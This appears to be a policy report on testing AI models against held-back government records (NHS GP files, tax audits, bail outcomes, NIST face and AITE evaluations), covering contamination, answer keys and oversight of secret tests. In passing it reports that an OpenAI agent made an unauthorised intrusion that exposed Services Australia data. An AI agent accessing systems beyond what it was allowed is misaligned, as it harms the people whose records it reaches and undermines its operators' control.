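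King's College London, one of the universities involved, says that both Foresight and its data stay under NHS control, so training Foresight on these records does not contaminate them for other developers' models. But the records can no longer serve as an unseen test for Foresight or any model built from it. Because the training data covered nearly everyone in England, NHS England could not solve this by testing on different patients. It would have to test Foresight on events after December 2023, and even then the model would already have trained on much of each patient's earlier history.

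### How a record-holder could support the claim

The best evidence is an outcome that occurred after the training cutoff, because a model can't have learned what hadn't happened yet. A recent date on the record is not enough, since the events it describes may be older. Of the 136 later trials in Fezzi's audit, 27 had reached their main completion date before 2024, so news of some outcomes could have spread long before the register changed. Similarly, a tax return filed this month describes income from an earlier period. The tester also has to trust the developer's stated cutoff, and DeepSeek doesn't publish one.

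Privacy measures can make this evidence unusable. MIMIC's custodians shift each patient's dates by a random amount, which makes patients harder to identify but hides when events happened. The researchers who combined MIMIC's Boston records with the Chicago-area records could reserve the latest Chicago-area admissions for testing, but had to split the Boston records at random. A health service that wants to rely on recent outcomes would need to keep the true dates inside its secure system.

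Access logs, which record who opened a file and when, can help show that no developer had an account and that nobody exported the reserved sample. They can't show what an authorised user later did with a copy, and an intruder may not appear in them. Services Australia learned of the June breach from an email that OpenAI sent almost twelve weeks later, which the agency didn't notice for another day and a half.

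The UK may have no single body with a complete log for GP records. Each practice controls its own patients' records (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*) and may share them with other organisations. An outside audit would make the evidence more convincing. Australia's national audit office, ANAO, found that Services Australia had no overarching framework for checking that it was managing clients' privacy effectively.

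A record-holder could also plant marker records, which are invented files with details found nowhere else, such as a made-up patient with an improbable combination of illnesses. If a model can complete that patient's history, some copy of the data has reached it. Putting a different marker in each research copy would show which copy leaked. The markers should go only in research copies because a fictitious patient in a live system could confuse staff.

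If a model does not reproduce a marker, that does little to show that restricted records stayed out of its training data. The records may have leaked before anyone planted the marker, or the leak may have involved only other files. The model may also have trained on the marker without memorising it, as the experiments with a few copies of a maths benchmark would suggest. Fezzi's recognition probe has the same weakness. Testers could remove the identifying number from a restricted file and ask a model to supply it. A correct answer would be strong evidence of a leak, but a wrong answer would not rule one out, because a model can learn about a case without being able to supply its number.

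Finally, developers could declare that they never obtained the records. Only they can search their training data, so a declaration that describes such a search is stronger evidence than a bare promise. But it can't cover what the developer failed to notice. For example, OpenAI did not document its agent's June intrusion until August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. Developers also can't search for records they aren't allowed to see. A public body could give them coded fingerprints of selected passages, but these would catch only exact copies, and someone could work out short or predictable passages by guessing.

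### Unseen records and unfamiliar kinds of record

How closely an unseen record resembles training data depends on the model. A new patient's file would be very similar to Foresight's training data, which contains billions of events in the same format. A general chatbot may have learned the relevant medicine but not the format of the records.

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) used restricted records of 2.1 million adults in north-west England. The records contained only entries in standard coding systems for diagnoses and medicines, with no doctors' notes, and averaged about 1,000 GP events per patient. The coding systems and most prescribing guidance are public, so a model could have learned both without seeing any patient's file. But a list of 1,000 coded events is very different from the web pages and books that chatbots mostly train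 on.

A low score on such files could therefore mean either that the model is bad at spotting unsafe prescriptions or that it has trouble reading long lists of codes. Testers could separate the two by presenting the same cases both as codes and as short written summaries. If the model did much better on the summaries, the format would be a large part of the problem, and a health service could fix that without waiting for a better model.

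## Can administrative records supply the right answers?

Administrative records contain many outcomes, but few can serve as an answer key without extra work. A prescription doesn't show whether the doctor made the right choice. Most audits cover only the tax returns that somebody chose to check, and a court finds out whether a defendant reoffends only if it releases them. Partial remedies exist, but they usually require paying experts or choosing cases at random.

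### What real records test that exams do not

Most tests of medical AI have used exam questions. *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025), from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, compares this to judging drivers by a written test on traffic rules, and cites a review in which only 5% of evaluations used real patient data. Unlike an exam question, which sets out the relevant facts in clear prose and has one correct answer, a patient's file contains abbreviations, outdated entries and long irrelevant passages. The reader has to identify the problem before solving it.

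BRIDGE, a benchmark from the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, is designed to capture some of this. It has 87 tasks in nine languages, such as finding symptoms in clinical notes, assigning medical codes and summarising reports. About a fifth of the tasks use online conversations between patients and doctors, and the rest use health records or case reports. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 92 on questions from the US medical licensing exam, scored 44.2 out of 100 on the benchmark. Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care* reports that the team later extended the comparison to 95 models, and the top score was 44.8.

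The two tests measure different things in different ways, so it would be a mistake to blame the 47-point gap on contamination. The BRIDGE score averages several kinds of mark. Some tasks are scored on correct answers, while the summarising tasks are scored on how many words and phrases a model's summary shares with a reference summary, and a good summary can share few of them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.6 at judging whether one statement follows from another but 9.9 at assigning medical codes. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) misreads this kind of average when it concludes that the best model handled fewer than half of the tasks.

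Unclear instructions also seem to account for part of the gap. When Wu and colleagues added five solved examples to each prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 43.8 to 55.5. No doctors took the test, so nobody knows how well they would score. The team also did not check the answers that came with the source datasets.

BRIDGE isn't a held-back test either, because it uses only datasets that people can download or request. Its builders checked whether models could continue test items word for word. Most tasks passed, but such checks miss reworded or translated copies. Any leaked items would have raised the BRIDGE scores and made the gap smaller.

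### An answer key for GP records

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, a study in north-west England, shows how hard it is to get an answer key from health records. The researchers had a database of 2,125,549 adults and obtained answers for 277 of them.

The researchers first looked for the answers in the records. When NHS staff review a patient's medicines, they enter a code for the result, such as a recommendation to stop a drug or to continue it. If these codes were reliable, medicines should change more often after a review that found a problem. But the rate of change within three months was 30.8% after reviews coded as finding a problem and 30.2% after reviews coded as finding none. The difference was no clearer over shorter or longer periods. The researchers could not tell why. Some patients may have refused the change, some doctors may have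 changed medicines for unrelated reasons, and some staff may have picked whichever code was quickest to enter.

They also tried prescribing safety indicators, which are expert-written rules that a computer can use to find problems such as an anti-inflammatory painkiller prescribed to someone with a peptic ulcer. The team turned ten of these rules into database searches but discarded two because of programming errors. A clinician reviewed 73 patients flagged by the other eight and, in 22 cases (30.1%), disagreed that the flagged problem needed action. The clinician accepted every case under the ulcer rule and under a rule about two heart drugs in people with heart failure, but only half of the cases under a rule about missing liver tests.

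Such rules could supply a large answer key for clear-cut errors, but they are much worse at identifying patients who have no problem. The researchers estimate that 41.5% of patients whom no rule had flagged still needed some change to their treatment. If the answer key listed all of these unflagged patients as safe, a model would be marked wrong for correctly flagging many of them.

So the main answer key came from the clinician, an expert in medication safety. The researchers chose 300 patients, 100 of whom the rules had flagged. Of the 200 the rules had not flagged, 100 were similar to the flagged patients, and the model had flagged half of the other 100. The researchers dropped 23 patients because of data problems. The model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, ran inside the same secure system as the records.

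The clinician found a problem that needed action in 206 of the 277 patients, and the model had flagged all of them, a sensitivity of 100%. It correctly cleared 59 of the other 71, a specificity of 83.1%. Overall, its yes-or-no answers were right for 95.7% of patients.

The model did much worse when it had to say what was wrong and what to do about it. It listed exactly the right problems for 121 of the 206 patients who had any, and proposed a fully correct remedy for 71 of those 121. Adding the 59 patients it correctly cleared gives 130 fully correct outputs out of 277, or 46.9%. The model's score on the same patients is therefore either 96% or 47%, depending on how much it must get right to match the answer key.

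Of the 178 errors the researchers counted, 86% came from misjudging the context rather than from wrong medical facts. For example, one woman had prescriptions for both 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg of the blood pressure drug ramipril, and the model recommended stopping the smaller one as a duplicate. Her doctor had intended a dose of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides.

The answer key is also imperfect, because it rests on the judgement of one clinician, who saw the model's output while reviewing each file. This can cause anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. To estimate the effect, the researchers ran the model ten times on each patient. It flagged 96.4% of the patients it had flagged before, but only 62.9% of those it had not flagged before remained unflagged. At those rates, a fresh run should agree with the clinician about 87.8% of the time. The clinician had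 agreed with the output on the screen 95.7% of the time, and the researchers treat the difference of 7.9 percentage points as the minimum effect of anchoring.

This estimate is rough, but it is a reason to doubt the perfect sensitivity in particular. A reviewer who has just read that a patient has no problems may search the file less thoroughly.

The clinician also had only the coded entries given to the model. If a GP's written notes explained an unusual prescription, both the clinician and the model would lack that explanation, and the answer key would record their shared mistake as the right answer.

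An answer key made this way may also favour the model it was made with. To compare other models, the researchers turned the clinician's comments on gpt-oss-120b into lists of correct answers, and used a language model to score the others against those lists. On a scale from 0 to 1, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.46 and Google's MedGemma 0.24. Some of that lead could come from how the lists were made, because if MedGemma spotted a real problem that both gpt-oss-120b and the clinician had missed, the list would not contain it and MedGemma would lose marks.

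A public body could avoid most of this by having two pharmacists read each file separately before any model's answer is available, with a third to settle disagreements. The obstacle is the extra work. With 277 patients, the 46.9% figure has a margin of error of about six points either way. Halving that margin would take about four times as many patients, and a second reader would double the work again. The NHS team could not have done this, because only clinicians who already had access to the data could take part, and the team lost access less than a month after finalising its system.

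### Why a tax test needs random audits

An audit is a better source of answers than a medication code, because an examiner asks the taxpayer for evidence that is not in the return. But tax authorities mostly audit returns that already look suspicious. A test set made from those audits would contain too few ordinary returns to measure how often a model wrongly flags honest taxpayers. It would also contain few examples of evasion that auditors don't know to look for, so a model could score well without detecting it.

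Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) show in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* how much the two groups can differ. They had access to 791,900 ordinary audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from 2014 and 71,900 random audits from 2010 to 2014. In the random audits, the share of people who had understated their tax by at least $200 rose with income. Yet in 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than any other group except people earning nearly $1 million, partly because it can check low earners' refund claims cheaply by post. A test set drawn from ordinary audits would have the same imbalance.

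The random audits come from the National Research Program, which the IRS runs to measure how much tax people fail to pay. The IRS divides taxpayers into groups, picks returns at random within each group and audits them line by line. Since it knows each return's chance of selection, it can weight the results to represent all taxpayers. If it audits one return in 100 in one group and one in 10,000 in another, each audited return in the second group counts 100 times as much as one in the first. A test of an AI model could use the same weights to estimate how the model would perform across all taxpayers.

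Random audits are scarce, however. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) puts the number at about 15,000 a year and falling, and notes the criticism that the audits burden people who have done nothing wrong. Their results are also slow to arrive. The IRS published its tax gap estimate for the tax years 2014 to 2016 in October 2022, according to *Tax Gap* (2024) by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. An answer key that old would hardly cover newer sources of income such as cryptocurrency.

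Examiners also miss some evasion, so the IRS statistically adjusts its estimates for what random audits failed to detect. GAO reports that this adjustment nearly doubles the estimated tax lost each year to underreporting by individuals, from $145 billion to $278 billion. The adjustment can correct a national total but can't identify the returns that examiners wrongly cleared. Black and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that random audits particularly miss evasion by people with high incomes.

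A senior examiner could improve the answer key by reviewing the returns on which the model and the audit disagree, without knowing which answer came from which. The examiner should also recheck some returns on which the model and the audit agree. Otherwise the review could only raise the model's score, because it would correct the audit's mistakes but miss any errors they share.

The IRS is testing AI models to choose returns for the research programme, with the aim of finding more errors per audit. Weighting can still make the sample representative as long as every return has some chance of selection and the IRS records that chance, but it cannot make up for kinds of return that the models never pick. GAO found that the IRS had not finished documenting how the selection models work.

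### Court outcomes that nobody can observe

Unlike a tax authority choosing whom to audit, a court can hardly choose whom to release by lottery. Any answer key based on reoffending therefore has a gap, because people in custody have little opportunity to commit new offences in the community. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody will learn whether that defendant would have turned up in court or committed another crime.

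Suppose 400 defendants look the same on paper, with similar charges and criminal records. The judge releases 100 of them and detains 300.

| | Released | Detained | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Would reoffend if released | 20 | 180 (nobody can observe this) | 200 |
| Rate | 20% | 60% | 50% |

The released defendants do better because the judge noticed something not in the file. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) gives demeanour as an example, since a defendant who seems responsible may be more likely both to be released and to come back to court.

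Suppose testers compare two models on these files. Model A forecasts a 50% risk for everyone in the group, which is correct given what the files contain. Model B forecasts 20%. The testers can check the forecasts only against the 100 people who went free, 20 of whom reoffended, so B looks perfect and A looks far too pessimistic. If the court trusted B and released all 400, it would expect 80 people to reoffend, but about 200 would.

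*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model built on such outcomes estimates the risk among people whom a judge already considered safe, although people think it estimates the risk among defendants in general. A test on the same outcomes has the same limitation.

Statistical corrections depend on assumptions about the people who were never released. Many methods assume that the file contains everything relevant that the judge knew, which would be false in this example. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) drops that assumption and therefore gives a range instead of a single score. With no assumptions at all, the true rate in the example could be anywhere from 5% (if none of the 300 detained defendants would have reoffended) to 80% (if all of them would). If the testers assume that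 detained defendants are at least as risky as released ones, but no more than three times as risky, the range narrows to between 20% and 50%, which is still too wide to say which model is better.

Differences between judges can also help with missing outcomes. Where a court assigns cases at random, a lenient judge sees the same mix of defendants as a strict one but releases more of them, so the lenient judge's cases have fewer missing outcomes. Some defendants, however, may have no outcomes under any judge. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial.

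The problem mostly disappears if the court wants a model only for people it has already decided to release, such as to plan their supervision. The test then covers the same population the model will be used on. A test meant to inform the release decision itself would need to report a range and the assumptions behind it.

Health records have a similar gap. Suppose a model warns that two of a patient's medicines could cause internal bleeding, but the GP noticed the same danger and stopped one of them the next day, and the patient stayed well. If the answer key consists of later hospital admissions, the model's correct warning counts as a false alarm.

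### Stand-ins and giveaways

Records often lack the outcome that matters, so testers use something close to it. The best-known failure of this kind, described by Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019, involved an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It gave patients risk scores based on how much their treatment was likely to cost. Costs rise with illness, but the health care system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted costs well, so it would have scored well on a test that used cost as the right answer.

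Even when audits are reliable, evaluators have to choose what to score. Black and colleagues trained some models to predict whether a taxpayer had understated their tax by more than $200 and others to predict the amount. The first kind concentrated audits on people with low and middle incomes, while the second shifted them towards high earners and brought in more revenue. Both used answers from the same random audits, so a tax authority would have to decide what it wants from a model before it could say which did better.

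A record can also indirectly reveal the answer. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) recommends checking whether models that forecast patients' futures rely on administrative shortcuts, such as discharge codes, instead of medical conditions. For instance, a code for transfer to a hospice would make it easy to predict that a patient will die soon.

These giveaways are easy to overlook. The organisers of a Dutch competition to predict births carefully separated the data from the outcomes, but still found one possible leak in how the national statistics office identifies couples who live together without registering. Such a leak would occur if, for example, an office inferred that two people were a couple because they later had a child together.

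To find fields that reveal the answer, testers can train a simple statistical model on one field at a time. If one administrative field predicts the outcome almost perfectly, it probably contains the answer. Testers can also avoid overwritten fields, like the enrolment figures in the cancer trial register, by using a copy of the record saved on the day of the decision.

### How predictable are the outcomes?

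Chance limits how well any model can forecast. Suppose each of 100 defendants has a 30% chance of reoffending. The best yes-or-no forecast is "no" for all of them, and it will be wrong about 30 times. This is one reason to ask for probabilities and check their calibration, meaning whether about 30% of the people given a 30% risk go on to reoffend.

The Dutch competition PreFer shows how well forecasts from administrative records do in practice. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) set out the plan. Many teams would use the same data, from 2020 or earlier, to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One part of the competition used government registers on the family, work, income, education and housing of about 5.9 million people. The other used a long-running survey, with known outcomes for 1,382 people. *Births are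 difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from 147 researchers.

The organisers scored entries by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted parents who did have a child) with recall (the share of actual parents whom the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best entry using the registers had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, for an F1 of 0.59. The best entry using the survey had a precision of 91% and a recall of 66%, for an F1 of 0.76. Both used a well-established method that combines many small decision trees. A language model fine-tuned on people's life histories written out as text had an F1 of 0.57 on the registers.

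The survey data led partly because more people in the survey sample had children (22%, against 15% in the registers), which makes a high F1 easier to reach. Adjusted for this, the best survey model scored 0.63, with a margin of error that included the register model's 0.59. But when Sivak and colleagues compared the two models on the same people, the register model still made larger errors.

The survey's big advantage was that it asked people whether they intended to have a child. A simple model using only that answer scored 0.64. No tax or housing record contains this information, and more records could not replace it. The register model improved little once it was trained on more than about 100,000 people.

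To find out how much of the remaining error came from chance, the researchers simulated conception and pregnancy. They assigned each simulated person an age, a partner or no partner, and a firm intention about having a child, then left conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure to chance. A model given these three facts about everyone reached an F1 of 0.88 to 0.96 on the simulated register population, depending on how many births resulted from failed contraception. Chance in conception and pregnancy therefore explains only part of the shortfall from a perfect score.

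The true ceiling for register data must be lower than that, though nobody knows by how much, because the simulated model had data on people's intentions, which the registers don't contain, and the simulation left out luck in jobs, health and relationships. In the real data, the five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child.

An earlier American competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, had even less success. In it, 160 teams used survey data on about 4,200 families, with nearly 13,000 variables, to predict six outcomes when the children were 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020 that, for the two most predictable outcomes, the best models' squared error was only about a fifth lower than that from guessing the average for everyone. For the other four, it was about a twentieth lower. A simple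 model with four variables did almost as well.

A public body should publish the score of a simple statistical model next to that of any AI model tested on the same records. A low score on reoffending may mean that the file doesn't contain what matters, and the simple model's score helps to show how hard the task is. The comparison has to be fair, though. In PreFer, a basic model using age, family and education had an F1 score of 0.19 on the registers, but it predicted a birth only when it put the chance above 50%. Several teams had tuned that threshold to get the highest F1, which makes their lead over the basic model look larger than it was.

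Checking prescriptions involves less luck than forecasting, because most of the relevant facts are already in the file. But errors in the answer key limit the score an accurate model can get. If the key is wrong about one patient in ten, a model that is right about every patient will score 90%, and a model that shares the reviewers' mistakes could score higher. Researchers could roughly estimate the error rate from how often two pharmacists disagree about the same file, but the NHS study had only one reviewer.

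## Where have public bodies already tested models on held-back records?

Public bodies have tested outside software on held-back records for years, but those records have nearly always been images. The closest precedent is NIST's face recognition testing, which uses photographs from visa applications, border crossings and police bookings. Health bodies in Britain and the United States have reserved medical scans for testing. No public body appears to run a comparable service for language models that read GP records, tax returns or court files. In the NHS medication study, researchers tested a language model on restricted records, but nobody had reserved those records for testing.

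### Face recognition at NIST

NIST tests face recognition software on two tasks. In one-to-one verification, as at a passport gate, the software checks whether two photographs show the same person. In one-to-many identification, it searches a large collection of photographs for a match, as when police try to identify a suspect.

Most of the photographs are administrative records that government agencies collected while doing other work. For a 2019 study of how accuracy varies between groups of people, NIST used about 18 million images of more than 8 million people, drawn from police booking photos, applications for immigration benefits, visa photos and pictures of people entering the country (Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT*). The main collection in Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, has 26.6 million police photos of 12.3 million people, which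 developers cannot get for training or testing. One of the report's smaller collections came from the internet, so NIST could keep secret only which pictures it had chosen.

The same researchers set out the procedure in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2019). A developer signs an agreement and sends NIST a compiled program, whose machine code does not readily reveal how it works. NIST first runs the program on a few sample images to check that it produces the same output as on the developer's computers. It then measures the program's speed, runs the full test and publishes the results. The program may not learn from the test photos or contact any other computer. If NIST catches the program trying to connect, it stops all of the developer's tests and deletes the developer's reports.

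Each developer may submit a program once every four months. Grother and colleagues say the limit is there to restrict how fast developers can tune their software to the test data and to save computing time.

Tests run at NIST can also use data that developers could not have at all, such as its collection of child exploitation images, which are illegal to possess in most countries.

This procedure hides the photos from the developer and the program's workings from NIST, but the developer has to give NIST a working copy. Face recognition companies already supply such copies to customers, and their software needs little computing power. By 2019 NIST had stopped accepting programs that required a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs large language models. Developers of closed language models are more reluctant to share copies of their models, and NIST would need much more powerful computers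 to run them.

The tests have measured large improvements. By 2018, at least 30 developers had beaten the most accurate program of late 2013. The two best programs left the right person out of their first 50 candidates in fewer than 0.1% of searches through police photos of 12 million people. Memorising test photos probably doesn't explain gains this widespread, but NIST can't rule out some overlap with training data. Many American police forces have published booking photos, commercial websites have copied them, and developers do not disclose which images they trained on.

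Administrative records often include details such as a person's age, sex and country of birth, so NIST can also compare accuracy between groups. Its 2019 study of nearly 200 programs found that most were more accurate for some groups than for others. Such differences remained in the September 2026 results, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026).

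### How wrong labels affected the face tests

As the software improved, mistakes in NIST's answer key began to matter more. The lowest error rate in the 2018 identification tests was 58 missed matches in 154,549 searches. Grother and colleagues examined the kinds of misses that remained. Some involved faces that had aged or been injured, which are fair tests of software for police use. Others came from clerical errors about who was in the photo, side views in a test of frontal photos, or pictures that did not show a face.

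Removing the known bad images could change which program came first. In one set of searches, Microsoft's program missed 0.21% of matches and NEC's missed 0.25%. With those images removed, Microsoft's missed 0.09% and NEC's 0.08%. Both gaps were tiny, but a buyer looking only at the ranking would have changed their mind about which program was better.

The one-to-one tests had a bigger problem, which was incorrect identity labels. If a record wrongly links photos of two different people, a program that correctly tells them apart is marked wrong. From February 2017 to January 2019, NIST used one collection of police photos, then replaced it with another that had much better identity labels. Measured error rates fell substantially as a result, according to *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* (2019). So for about two years, the published figures had made the software look less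 accurate than it was. Developers could not easily prove this because they could not inspect the photos.

In a presentation, the face recognition company ROC (2024) complained that it was unclear what errors remained in tests on which the best programs had nearly perfect scores. It suggested that NIST analyse these errors and share its findings with developers.

NIST still runs the programme under new names, having split it into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, for matching faces, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation, for other analysis of face images. It suspended both until 8 September 2025 to update its computers and bring in new datasets (Biometric Update, *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*). In October 2026 it set a new minimum one-to-one accuracy for developers entering the one-to-many test (Singal, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry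 into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). Such a requirement saves computing time and reduces the number of weak programs run on the reserved photos.

### Medical scans held back for testing

In 2020 NHSX, then the technology unit of England's health service, helped set up the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database. Hospitals contributed chest X-rays, other scans and clinical information about the patients. The organisers gave approved researchers and companies access to about half of the data for developing models, and held back the rest for testing.

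They then tested outside models on the reserved scans in a pilot. Published accounts differ on whether there were four models or five. The pilot shows that a health service can run such a test, but it included too few models to show whether the service could handle a steady flow of submissions.

The database had an advantage over many medical records because a laboratory test for the virus could supply an answer independent of the scan. But an infected patient can have a normal X-ray, so a model that correctly finds nothing wrong with the lungs could be marked wrong for missing Covid-19. A test set collected during an emergency also becomes outdated quickly, because vaccination and new variants change what a typical patient looks like.

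The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a repository funded by the US National Institutes of Health and hosted by the University of Chicago, routinely reserves some of the data it collects for testing. It releases scans from about 80% of patients to the public, with identifying details removed, and holds back those from about 20%.

Baughan and colleagues described in 2023 how MIDRC chooses patients for its reserved collection. It uses stratified sampling, which begins by sorting patients into groups, or strata, that share the same race, age band, sex, ethnicity, Covid-19 status and type of scan. MIDRC then divides each stratum between the public and reserved collections. If a stratum contains 100 patients, about 80 go to the public collection and 20 to the reserved one. This helps because picking a fifth of all patients at random can leave small groups badly represented. If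 50 patients in a collection of 5,000 belong to a minority group, a random fifth should contain about 10 of them but could easily contain 5 or 15.

The researchers tested stratified sampling on 5,000 patients and compared it with simple random selection over 2,000 trials. Stratified sampling produced better-balanced collections, except for very rare groups. The exception is understandable, because strata quickly become small, and a stratum of two patients can't be divided 80:20. For example, six categories of race, five age bands, two sexes, two ethnicities, two Covid-19 results and three types of scan would make 720 strata, with an average of seven patients in each.

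At one count, MIDRC's public collection had 41,556 patients and its reserved collection had 12,629, or about 23% of the total. MIDRC assigns patients rather than scans to each collection, so a model should not be trained on one X-ray of a patient and tested on another. MIDRC has also developed a measure of how heavily tests reuse its images.

However, balancing the two collections makes the test easier in one respect. If both contain scans from the same hospitals, a model trained on the public collection will already have learned from those hospitals' scanners and working habits. Its score may overstate how well it would do at a hospital that contributed no scans. MIDRC could measure this by also reserving every patient's scans from a few hospitals.

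A health service could use stratified sampling to choose which GP records to reserve, but it could not publish the other 80%. A patient is much easier to identify from a long medical history than from a chest X-ray, even with the names removed.

### Testing a model on another country's registers

Another way to test a model on unseen records is to use records from a different country. Shmatko and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained Delphi-2M to forecast a person's future illnesses from their past ones. They trained it on about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a research collection of health data from British volunteers, then tested it on records of 1.9 million people in Denmark without changing its parameters.

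The forecasts were only somewhat less accurate in Denmark, which is good evidence that the model had learned patterns that hold outside its training data. The drop is hard to attribute to a single cause because UK Biobank volunteers are healthier than the average Briton, and doctors in the two countries may record the same illness differently. The test was part of the research project that developed the model, with Danish co-authors, so it was not an independent service open to other developers.

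This approach could help test Foresight, the NHS model, because Danish registers would supply records of patients who were not in its training data. The NHS could send the model to Denmark so that the records stay there, but it would first need to be confident that Foresight could not reproduce details about English patients.

Such a test would work for only some models. Delphi-2M reads diagnosis codes, which are similar in both countries. A model that checks prescriptions in English GP records would also have to process Danish drug names, guidelines and doctors' notes, and a low score could reflect any of these differences.

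### NIST's new programme for AI models

NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which began in July 2026, extends hidden testing beyond faces. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), outside organisations can take part as data providers, which supply an unpublished dataset and a task and learn how leading models perform on it, or as model providers, which supply a model and learn how it compares with others. A tax authority could in principle be a data provider and so would not have to build its own testing service.

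NIST's road map has four phases. In the first, NIST will accept very few additional tests and models while it works out how to collaborate with outsiders. In the second, it will accept a small number of both and try a wider variety of tasks. In the third, it will accept a large number of both, and in the fourth it will continue to expand and adapt to new needs. NIST has set no dates because the timing depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part. It hopes to eventually have hundreds of tests and run them automatically.

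NIST wants AITE to become secure enough for operational data that count as controlled unclassified information, a US category for unclassified information that the government must still protect. Federal health and tax records can fall into this category. NIST already promises to protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information (NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*), but none of AITE's first three tests uses administrative records. They use laboratory measurements, images of DNA sequencing data and frames from scripted videos.

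AITE opened with results from one open-source model, which NIST identifies only as "Example Model 1". In mid-August 2026, *AITE Test Results* still listed no other model. Lower scores are better in all three tests.

| Test | Model's task | Trials | Score (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures) | Estimate the chances that an image shows two dots, one or none | 641 | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
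| Genomics | Judge whether a list of genetic variants is entirely correct | 10,000 | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

The genomics score is the average of how often the model accepts an incorrect list and how often it rejects a correct one (NIST (2026)). A coin toss would score 0.5, as would giving the same answer every time, so the example model did worse than guessing. NIST deliberately chose difficult parts of the genome, which may help explain this.

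AITE's test of one model has shown that its software works, but not yet that developers will submit their best models. NIST also warns against expecting results on so few tasks to carry over to new ones. A good score on scripted emergencies would therefore be weak evidence that a model can read a court file.

### Can outsiders check a secret test?

Outsiders cannot inspect the questions in any of these schemes, so they could not tell if a tester chose unrepresentative cases, used a faulty answer key or made a scoring mistake.

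Truong and colleagues propose publishing the test's design but not its content. In the GP example, a health service would publish how it selected patients, which years the records covered and what counted as an unsafe prescription. It would also report how many pharmacists reviewed each file and how often they disagreed. None of this would reveal a patient's record or give a developer the answer to a particular case. Outsiders could then judge whether the test measures what the health service says it does.

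AITE's public safety test shows what outsiders can learn this way. NIST (2026) keeps the images secret but publishes the task, the source of the answers and the scoring formula, which is more than Truong and colleagues ask for, since they would allow the scoring rule to stay secret. The formula treats a false alarm as 20 times as costly as a missed emergency, and assumes that only 1% of cases are emergencies. Together these choices give:

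score = miss rate + 1,980 × false alarm rate

A fire chief could reasonably object to these weights without seeing any images, because missing a fire seems much worse than having a dispatcher check some pictures unnecessarily. However, a system that constantly raised false alarms would also be useless.

Readers can also use the formula to check the published result. There are 3,000 trials, so even one false alarm would add at least 0.66 to the score. The example model could therefore score 0.069 only if it raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the emergencies. That would be impressive, but the specification also gives the formula before NIST rescales it, and in that form a program that always answers "no" would score 0.01. If the published figure uses the unscaled formula, the model did worse than a program that ignores the images. NIST could remove the doubt by publishing the two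 error rates separately, along with the score of a program that always gives the same answer.

The published description of NIST's old police photos, however, would not have shown outsiders which identity labels were wrong. Finding such errors requires access to the records, so a public body could let an independent examiner work inside its secure system, re-mark a random sample of cases and publish the error rate. For GP records, the examiner could be a pharmacist from another health service who had no part in writing the original answer key.

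Testing a well-known open-weight model would provide another check, because researchers elsewhere could run the same model on their own records and see whether it made similar errors. This works only if the tester names the model. AITE's example model is open source, but it is listed as "Example Model 1", so other researchers can't tell which model to run. NIST plans to identify the models it lists in future results.

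### When the government grades what it builds or buys

Secrecy is harder to justify when the tester has an interest in the result. A health service that helped to build a model might choose test cases that favour the model. A tax authority that has already signed a contract for a model might prefer not to publish a low score. Staff who have spent years on a project may also bias the results unintentionally, because they believe the cases the model gets wrong are unusual and do not belong in the test.

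The face recognition tests partly separate these roles. Border officers in the Department of Homeland Security use the software to check travellers, while NIST, which tests it, is part of the Department of Commerce and does not use it for that work. But in a report on software for checking travellers, NIST thanks the border agency for its support and other Homeland Security staff for supplying images. An agency that will use the software can therefore influence which images NIST can test it on. Those images also make the test realistic, because nobody else has the agency's photographs.

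A government could reduce the conflict by dividing the work. The tax authority would supply returns and audit findings, and a separate testing institute or national audit office would choose the sample, run the models and publish every result, including those of models that the government had built or bought. The tester would publish the design before testing began, so that nobody could change the rules after seeing which model was ahead. AITE follows part of this approach by posting results for all submitted systems (NIST's *AITE Overview*), but submission is voluntary, so a developer can avoid a bad score by not submitting.

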